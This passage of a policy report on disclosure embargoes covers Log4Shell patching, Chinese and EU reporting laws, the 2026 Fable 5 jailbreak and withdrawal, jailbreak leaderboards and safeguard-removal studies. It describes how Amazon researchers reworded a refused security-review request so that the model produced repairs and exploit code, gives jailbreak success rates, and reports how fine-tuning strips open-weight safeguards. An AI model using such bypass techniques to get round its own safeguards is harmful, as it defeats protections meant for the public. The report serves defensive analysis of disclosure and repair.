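One company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable servers less than two hours after the flaw was published, and five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Some of this traffic came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines, and defenders often couldn't tell it from real attacks. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) found that the researchers mostly lost interest within days, while malicious scanning continued throughout the two months it measured.

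By July 2022, the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used Log4j, and it thought there had been fewer successful attacks than many experts had predicted. The public response may be part of the reason. But the board also found that many organisations kept no record of such attacks and few had to report them, so the true number could be much higher. The response still took a lot of work. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on it, about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

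### Ready, shipped and installed

A fix for a shared component is ready when the component's maintainers release a corrected version. It is shipped when a vendor releases an update to its own product that includes the corrected version, and installed when a customer starts running the updated product.

Apache had its first fix ready 16 days after the report. Each vendor then had to issue a patch for its own products, so Apache's fix was not a "one-size-fits-all patch", as Senator Rob Portman pointed out at the hearing.

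Well-run projects released fixes quickly. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) found that the open-source projects it studied that used Log4j 2 took an average of 5.8 days to release a first fix. Most did not move to a Log4j version free of the later flaws until after the second quarter of 2022, probably because those flaws were less serious.

The more libraries there were between a project and Log4j, the longer the fix took to reach it. Java projects usually specify the exact version of each library they use, so a corrected version does not reach them until somebody edits that number and releases the project again. The project closest to Log4j has to do this first, then the one that uses it, and so on. If each of five projects took ten days, the last would release its fix after 50 days. In some other programming languages, projects are commonly set to use the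 newest compatible version, so they get fixes automatically but can also get new bugs.

Two studies of Java packages seem to disagree about how long the updates took. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) found that 73% of packages had moved to Log4j 2.17.0 or later within three months, and 95% within a year. The median was 10 days for packages that updated in a bug-fix release, but 109 days for those that updated in a major new version. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that 65% of affected libraries were still vulnerable after three months, and that the share took 308 days to fall to half.

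The difference comes mostly from which packages each team counted. Tanaka and colleagues started with 10,650 packages that used Log4j directly, but their percentages appear to cover only the 2,210 updates they found, so packages that never updated don't lower them. Zhang and colleagues included libraries that never updated and those that depended on Log4j indirectly, so their figure is the better guide to how many libraries were still dangerous to use. They also found that 94% of the vulnerable versions released after the flaw became public had inherited it through another library.

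It is harder to measure whether customers installed the fixes. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Zhang and colleagues checked 973 fairly popular projects that used Log4j. ITPro's *Log4j* reports that Veracode, a company that tests software for flaws, examined 38,278 applications using Log4j at 3,866 organisations. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) counts downloads from Maven Central, which the company runs.

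| Date | What the figure covers | Share still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2021 | Affected packages with no fixed version (Google) | 75% |
| March 2022 | Latest versions of affected libraries (Zhang and colleagues) | 65% |
| October 2022 | Latest versions of affected libraries (Zhang and colleagues) | 50% |
| April 2023 | GitHub projects using Log4j (Zhang and colleagues) | 40% |
| December 2023 | Applications using Log4j (Veracode) | 2.8% |
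| 2025 | Downloads of Log4j (Sonatype) | 13% |

The first three rows are about shipping. The others come closer to measuring installation, but each has a bias. Organisations that have their software tested are probably more careful than average, so Veracode's figure may be too low. Download counts can mislead in both directions. An automated system may download an old version every night, while a program that someone installed in 2020 and never updated produces no downloads.

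The vulnerable share of Log4j downloads fell from 40% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. It was still 13% in 2025, or about 40 million downloads that year, four years after the fix was ready. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. Sonatype sells tools for finding old components, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but it also has the most complete data. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer.

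Embargoes usually end when fixes are ready or shipped, but users aren't protected until the fixes are installed. Every vendor can therefore report that it is ready while almost none of its customers are safe. The developer of a closed model avoids most of this problem because it can ship and install a change in one step, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. An AI developer that reports having a fix should say whether the fix is ready, shipped or installed.

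### Whether more secrecy would have helped

With more time in private, Apache might have produced a better fix. It rushed out version 2.15.0 and had to replace it within four days. If a few experts had tried to break the fix first, users might have had to update once or twice instead of four times. But publicity brought in reviewers who probably would not have been included in an embargo. Apache credits Kai Mindermann, who worked at the consulting company iC Consult, with discovering that 2.15.0 was incomplete, and nobody choosing experts in November would have had an obvious reason to include Mindermann.

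A small embargo could also have given a few well-placed companies time to prepare. Firewall makers could have had rules ready, as Pauley and colleagues recommend for embargoes in general. With so few companies informed, the embargo might well have held for two weeks, since Log4Shell had gone unreported for eight years. Apache would have needed to develop the fix in a private repository, as the Linux kernel developers do for hardware flaws.

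It is much less likely that an embargo could have covered the vendors further along the chain. Open-source libraries release their updates in public, so the first one to ship the corrected Log4j would have revealed the flaw, however trustworthy its maintainers were. In a chain of five releases, the other four could not have been finished before that first one.

The slow response after publication is also evidence against a long embargo. After three months of worldwide publicity, with governments and customers demanding action, 65% of affected libraries were still vulnerable. For a 90-day embargo to work, maintainers would have had to act faster, most of them without knowing why, and secrecy does not make updating easier. Nalley (2022), in *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, told the senators that updating quickly remained a significant hurdle for the whole industry.

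If Apache had published the report on 24 November, people could have protected themselves before there was a fix by deleting the lookup file, but they would have had to find every copy of Log4j and edit it by hand while attackers were already scanning. The evidence better supports a compromise in which the people writing the fix and the firewall rules get a week or two of real secrecy, followed by an announcement to everyone at once. Apache kept quiet for about that long, but it left the fix in public view and gave the firewall companies no time to prepare.

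Apache could also have announced an urgent Log4j update a few days ahead, as OpenSSL did for its own library in 2016. Organisations could then have started looking for their copies of Log4j, which was one of the slowest steps and could be done without knowing the flaw. This would have been riskier for Log4j than for OpenSSL, because the 2016 talk had already described the danger of JNDI lookups. Once the proposed changes were public, attackers who read an announcement would have known exactly where to look.

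## Governments that must be told or step in

Organisers of an embargo who choose which vendors to tell cannot always control which governments find out. China requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry, and the European Union has required reports of some flaws since September 2026. In the United States, news of a jailbreak reached the White House in June 2026, and within two days the developer had taken two AI models offline worldwide.

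### China's two-day rule

China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on 1 September 2021. They apply to companies that supply hardware or software in China, network operators there, and people who look for or publish flaws. A supplier that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if there is no fix and nobody has exploited the flaw. The report must identify the product and version, and describe the flaw's technical features and the harm it could do. The ministry passes reports on to the national computer emergency team and to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security.

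Finders have no such deadline. The rules encourage but do not require them to report to government databases. Finders generally may not publish a flaw before the supplier has a fix. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except suppliers of network products.

Alibaba Cloud's email to Apache about Log4Shell seems to fit that exception, because Apache supplies Log4j. An email to CERT/CC probably would not have fit, because a coordinator doesn't supply products. A Chinese finder can therefore warn a foreign developer directly, but may break the law by asking a foreign coordinator to warn twenty developers.

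The ministry said it heard about Log4Shell from other security professionals on 9 December 2021, the day attacks became widely known. On 22 December the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing threat information for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly.

The punishment was mild, and it is not clear that Alibaba Cloud had broken the two-day rule, which covers a supplier's own products. The company had found a flaw in someone else's library, although some of its own products may have contained it. The ministry seems to have expected more from Alibaba Cloud, as a partner, than the rules require of a finder. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that it is safest to tell the ministry at once.

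### Whether the reports reach state hackers

The main fear is that China's intelligence services use the reports to attack foreign systems before anyone can fix them. In *Sleight of Hand*, published by the Atlantic Council in 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the national emergency team shares flaws with partners that include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that runs hacking operations. Microsoft said in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rules probably helped explain why Chinese groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws.

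Cary and Del Rosso give evidence about who has access, but they don't show that a reported flaw became an attack. Microsoft's argument rests mainly on timing, and later counts do not show a steady rise. Google's researchers attributed seven previously unknown flaws to Chinese espionage groups in 2022, twelve in 2023 and five in 2024. These numbers are small and include only the attacks that someone detected. Log4Shell doesn't show whether reported flaws become attacks either, because the ministry did not get an early report.

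The fear is reasonable but unproven, and an organiser cannot test it during a case. It is therefore prudent to assume that Chinese intelligence officers could read about a flaw two days after any Chinese supplier learns of it.

### Jailbreaks and Chinese developers

The Chinese rules do not mention AI models, so it is uncertain whether a developer must report a jailbreak. There is a fairly strong argument that it must, because a chat app is a software product and a Chinese national standard from 2020 defines a vulnerability broadly, as an exploitable weakness that can arise at any stage from design to operation. But the rules are written for flaws in a particular version that a supplier can repair. Nearly every model has some jailbreaks, so a developer that took the duty literally might have to file reports constantly.

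A serious jailbreak would be harder to ignore if it came with a formal notice and a publication date. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably report it, given what happened to Alibaba Cloud.

The damage would depend on the attack. A jailbreak that extracts dangerous knowledge would be of little use to a government that can train its own models without safeguards or download an open-weight one. An attack that hijacks AI agents to read their users' mail would be far more valuable to spies, who could use it on every foreign product until the embargo ended.

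It would therefore make sense to tell Chinese developers early about jailbreaks of the first sort, especially because those embargoes fail if even one capable model stays unprotected. With an agent attack, an organiser might wait to tell them until a few days before publication, as coordinators sometimes do with vendors they don't trust to keep a long embargo. In that time, a developer could put a safety classifier in front of its own service but probably could not retrain an open-weight model. The delay would also harm people in other countries who run Chinese open-weight models.

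### The European Union's 24 hours

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. Most of them apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report a flaw once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

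A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw has been exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through one website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then normally informs its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

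An ordinary embargo triggers none of this, because nobody has used the flaw in an attack yet. If attackers find the flaw during the embargo, more than two dozen governments may soon learn of it, but by then CERT/CC would probably already want to publish early. The EU rule is much easier to combine with an embargo than China's is.

Manufacturers cannot postpone their own reports, but they can ask the national team to delay passing on the details. The act specifically allows such a delay when a flaw is part of a coordinated disclosure. The delay must have a security justification and last no longer than strictly necessary. In exceptional cases, such as when wider sharing would create a serious and imminent risk, even ENISA at first receives only a general description.

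The act can apply to AI, but it fits AI models awkwardly. It covers a chat app that people install, and probably also the model on the developer's servers if the app needs it to work. A model that people reach only through a website is usually a service, which the act mostly leaves to other laws. Free open-source software is outside the act unless someone supplies it commercially. A company that makes money from an open-weight model might be covered, but the act defines software as computer code, and lawyers could dispute whether a file of parameters qualifies.

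The requirement that the attacker lacked the owner's permission creates a further gap. Someone who jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own home computer has the owner's permission, because they are the owner. A closed model runs on a system that belongs to the developer or its cloud provider, so the case for reporting is stronger. The case is clearest when an attacker hijacks a customer's AI agent.

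The EU's AI Act, a separate law, also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. That duty concerns actual harm, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak found in testing would not trigger it.

### An American clearinghouse

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Section 2(d) established a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle cybersecurity flaws together. Anthropic promised in the same document to take part in the clearinghouse. It is unclear whether the clearinghouse has handled any cases. Published accounts of the year's two best-known AI disclosures describe companies going directly to senior officials or individual agencies, and don't mention the clearinghouse.

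### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic gave it safety classifiers that blocked most requests related to hacking, including many harmless ones.

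Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of these safeguards. Kahn (2026) describes the method in *Fortune*, drawing on a review by Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but when they reworded the request, it produced repairs, which required finding the flaws. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

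*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested telling Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jassy did so that day. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern.

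That account comes from people familiar with Amazon, and it makes the warning sound almost accidental. But according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

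The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. Axios also reports that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and that the government had not objected.

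Shortly after 5 p.m., Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed permission before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Talks in Washington had deadlocked by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. In his letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for flaws in its own safeguards, coordinate future releases with the government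 and report malicious use, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

### Three accounts of the same jailbreak

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the government's account, which David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave on X. Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that because Anthropic itself had treated the model as a cyberweapon, any way past its safeguards must be serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened".

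There were other reasons for distrust. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but Sacks said the dispute had nothing to do with the decision.

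Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. When it repeated Amazon's tests, less capable models found the same flaws. All eight other models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration. Five were Anthropic's own, two were OpenAI's and one was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Moussouris thought defenders need a model to perform the technique, and that blocking it would only weaken the model for them. About 100 security professionals called for an end to the controls in an open letter, saying that models from OpenAI and Moonshot could review code in much the same way. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers behind it were not designed for publicly available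 AI systems.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers little they didn't already have. They are weaker evidence that the technique works on other models, because a model with looser safeguards may answer the request without any jailbreak. The tests also don't fully address the government's concern. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos, and a flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. But Amazon had not reached the model's more dangerous abilities, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

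On the available evidence, Anthropic was right about how severe the jailbreak was. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic responded well on the Friday, because it and the government disagree about when the government first asked for anything. Even if Anthropic refused a clear request, the government acted against one developer over results that models from at least two other developers could reproduce.

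### What other finders and rivals might conclude

Amazon told the developer first, as is usual. The government then acted about a day after hearing of the jailbreak, but the repair took two weeks. A finder that wants a quiet fix would have good reason not to tell officials about the next jailbreak. It might also hesitate to tell the developer if it relies on the model. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and others were sorry they never got to use Fable 5.

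A rival could instead conclude that telling officials about a competitor's jailbreak may take that competitor's best product off the market. There is no evidence that anyone went to officials for that purpose in June. Axios did not identify the five other companies or say what they wanted, and Jassy's warning covered every leading developer. But developers deciding whether to join an embargo would have to consider that the other members are competitors who can report their jailbreaks to the White House.

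A developer would also have less reason to test whether a shared jailbreak works on its own model, because a positive result creates a record that could be used against it. But an embargo on jailbreaks depends on those tests to show which models are affected. A developer under pressure also has a reason to point out that rivals' models do the same thing, as Anthropic did.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, warned in Nolan's article that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so the immediate effect on that company was more reporting. This does not show that Anthropic will share more with its competitors. It has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. However, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored*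 (2026) noted that OpenAI was not in the initial group and suggested distrust as a possible reason.

The threat of having a model withdrawn also gives developers a strong reason to fix jailbreaks quickly. They would still have that reason if the government applied the same standard to every model with the same weakness, and a company would then gain much less by reporting the weakness only in a rival's model.

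### A disclosure that began with a government

The companies handling the Spectre and Meltdown flaws told one another about them but not the US government. According to a joint statement that Anthropic published, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December 2026, and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The two companies are withholding the exact dates when they reported the specific weaknesses, so outsiders cannot work out how long this embargo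 lasted.

| Who | What they are known to have learned |
|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | The companies' progress, from the summer of 2026 |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery, from its US partner by 3 December |
| Six other technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft | Enough to join Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the NSA's call on 2 December; whether these six had details is not public |
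| The public | That discoveries existed, on 2 December; who had made them, officially, on 5 December |

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency learned of the discovery through classified channels, and that its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed it was new and valid. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. None of these accounts makes clear whether other governments or the maintainers of widely used encryption software had any details before the announcement.

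Telling a government first made more sense here than it would for a jailbreak, because vendors could switch to the newer standards without knowing what was wrong with the old ones. A developer can't build a defence against a jailbreak without learning something about it.

The partial announcement still caused confusion. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, while a joint statement with two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had published unrelated research on newer cryptography two days earlier. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. The companies' statement three days later was partly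 meant to calm people.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published attacks on two cryptographic algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected systems in use, because one algorithm was a proposed signature scheme and the other was a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. The December weaknesses do affect cryptography in use, which is a good reason to keep the methods secret.

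The NSA is an awkward recipient for such a secret because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. No public evidence shows that it has exploited the weaknesses, but outsiders would be unlikely to see any. The same problem makes China's reporting system hard to judge. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026). VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

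A pause stops only American companies from finding more weaknesses. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and they noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Reuters reported that Anthropic had stopped its work in October and Google in November, according to a summary by Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. That report included an estimate that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The estimate measures general ability, so it is a poor guide to how soon a Chinese team might find the same weaknesses, but it gives little reason to expect that they will stay secret for years.

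The NSA is considering wider restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to Yang's summary, researchers doing sensitive work might need security clearances, and companies would have to submit major code-breaking discoveries to the agency first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory. If they were, American AI companies would have to give some discoveries to the NSA before telling the vendors whose products were at risk. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the plan would not work, because foreign companies could do the same research and no government can monopolise mathematics.

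## What counts as a fix for a closed model and for an open one

A vendor in an embargo is expected to have a fix ready by the publication date, but it is less obvious what an AI developer should have ready. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* divides safeguards into those in the model itself, which depend on its training data and refusal training, and those around it, such as monitoring and access limits. The developer of a closed model can change both kinds at any time, but the developer of an open-weight model controls neither in the copies that other people run.

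### Four repairs for a closed model

The quickest repair is a filter, a simple rule that blocks text matching a known pattern. It needs no training, so a developer could probably have one running within hours. A rule that matches the exact wording of one jailbreak blocks very few innocent requests, but attackers can get round it by rewording. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected jailbreaks copied word for word from the internet to work poorly, because developers block the well-known ones. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, they kept the ideas but wrote new prompts, many of which worked on two of the four leading models they compared.

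A safety classifier can detect the meaning of a request, so rewording is less likely to defeat it. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that persuading the model not to refuse does not disable the classifier. Some classifiers examine the model's internal representations as well as the text, which Timm and colleagues say can make them harder to fool.

A precise classifier takes weeks to build, but a crude one can protect users in the meantime. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. People who asked about symptoms or lab results often got the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff narrowed the block over several weeks. They rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and tested it.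 The new version, released on 7 August, cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%.

Retraining the model itself usually means waiting for a new version, and the results are hard to predict. Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that worked reliably on Grok 4.3's biology safeguards, and none worked reliably on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four subjects they tested, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker.

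Developers can also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and suspend the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic monitors for misuse after the fact, alongside its classifiers, access controls and safety training. Monitoring for a new jailbreak can start on the day the developer hears about it. It blocks no requests, though innocent people may lose their accounts. But an attacker may already have a dangerous answer by the time anyone notices.

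| Repair | Time needed | Cost to ordinary users | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours to days | Small if the rule is narrow | Little, unless they test for it |
| Safety classifier | Days for a crude one, weeks for a precise one | High at first, lower after refinement | Blocked or diverted requests |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Hard to predict | A new version, or changed answers |
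| Account monitoring | Can start at once | Some wrongful suspensions | Almost nothing |

Only the weeks for a precise classifier come from published cases. The other times are rough estimates.

Outsiders can detect some repairs even if the developer announces nothing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 expert-written biology prompts. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

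Such tests could show whether a developer has made a promised repair. But during an embargo, people could also use them to notice that a model has started refusing one kind of request, and may guess where its weakness was, as they do with software patches. They would learn less than from a patch, because a refusal reveals the subject but not the technique.

### Anthropic's repair in June 2026

The best-documented fix for a jailbreak is the classifier Anthropic built to block Amazon's technique and get Fable 5 back online. Anthropic finished it in under three weeks, before the government lifted its controls after 18 days.

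According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more in its announcement, so outsiders can judge how well the fix works but not how much harmless work it disrupts.

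Other developers may not be able to work as fast. Anthropic already had classifiers to improve, and in the month before the launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It was also in an unusual hurry because its best model was offline. But negotiations took up some of the 18 days, so the engineering may have taken less time.

The withdrawal also made the repair safer than a repair during an ordinary embargo, because nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 while the model was offline. A developer that keeps its model running during an embargo leaves it exposed until the classifier is ready, unless it first adds a cruder block.

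### Why the weakness remains

Amazon's technique worked because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model much worse at fixing code, so it trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour.

Anthropic also builds in a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only those requests. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got no further than this margin. A wider margin protects against more unreported jailbreaks, but it also blocks more innocent users.

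The 99% figure covers one technique, and an attacker can switch to another. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 parts, which fit together in more than 100 million ways. If a developer blocks one combination, the others may still work, but a defence against one part may weaken every combination that uses it.

A developer should therefore test a repair on new variations of the attack as well as the original. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak testers find into a reusable template. Cisco (2026), which compared 15 models, suggests that developers publish success rates for each family of attacks with each model release. During an embargo, the finder could write new variations without seeing the repair, which would make it harder for a developer to pass the test by blocking only the exact prompts in the report.

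A model could do well on such a test and still have the weakness. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and its engineers expect some jailbreaks to exploit a basic ability and to take a long time to deal with. A realistic fix for a jailbreak makes the attack rare, expensive or not very useful.

### How unequal closed developers are

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives an idea of how much developers differ. Timm and colleagues used a program to assemble 1,000 jailbreaks at random from their 67 parts, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They had 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

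Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much. They began with eight requests per subject and kept the jailbreaks that worked on at least half. The survivors faced 24 more requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. These are the results for the newest model from each of four developers in June and July 2026:

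| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost for Grok's weakest subject, hacking, at $24. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because when 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

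The costs are useful for comparing models, but they are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The jailbreak count is probably too low, because the automatic scoring missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a check. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. Most importantly, they left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can work well against the strongest defences. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore don't mean those models are safe.

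These differences limit what an embargo can achieve. If an attacker can get similar help from a model that costs $58 to break, keeping one more jailbreak secret does little to protect the public. An embargo is more useful when the attack works on models that are otherwise hard to break, or when the easily broken models lack the dangerous ability.

A single deadline for every developer would also favour those that already have good defences. The most robust safeguards in FAR.AI's tests came from more than a year of repeated improvement. A developer with no suitable classifier would have to build one during the embargo, while rivals that already had one would only have to adjust it.

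Weak developers can improve, though. A FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes recent progress to targeted investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. In a separate ranking by F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom in August 2026. Grok 4.7 is third in a later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5's method is different from FAR.AI's, so Grok might not have risen as far on FAR.AI's tests.

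More recent results still show a gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan measured 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 of them for an even chance of breaking the first model and about 12 for the second. Account monitoring therefore has more time to catch an attacker on the first model, since 50 suspicious requests are easier to notice than 12. But one successful attempt yields only one harmful answer, whereas FAR.AI was looking for jailbreaks that work repeatedly.

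### What a new version cannot repair

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make anyone use it. By August 2025, people had downloaded leading open-weight models about 400 million times from one website alone, according to Cisco. Someone who wants harmful answers has a good reason to keep an old copy, and can also remove the safeguards from a new one.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards. It covered models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team tried nine tampering methods on each of the 21 models. Most trained the model a little more on chosen examples, and one altered its internal representations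 while it ran.

For each method and model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They picked the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results would have exaggerated the danger. When the researchers tried only to maximise harmful answers, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%, so it might have agreed to help with almost anything but been of little use.

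The team scored the harmful answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model complied fully and gave a specific, convincing answer. Every model scored above 0.74, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special hardening scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Even extra training on harmless examples, which a company might do to adapt a model to its business, weakened the safeguards.

Hardening helped very little. One method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's result on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with the model. The team also applied seven hardening methods itself, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a weakened attack, so hardening may still be worthwhile against accidents and low-effort attacks.

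Most of these models are far too small to give expert help with a weapon. The team ran only a few tests on larger ones, but the results were similar. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after training on just 64 harmful examples. The tests also covered only models that had learned to refuse. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, but this has to be done before training, so it can't serve as a repair during an embargo.

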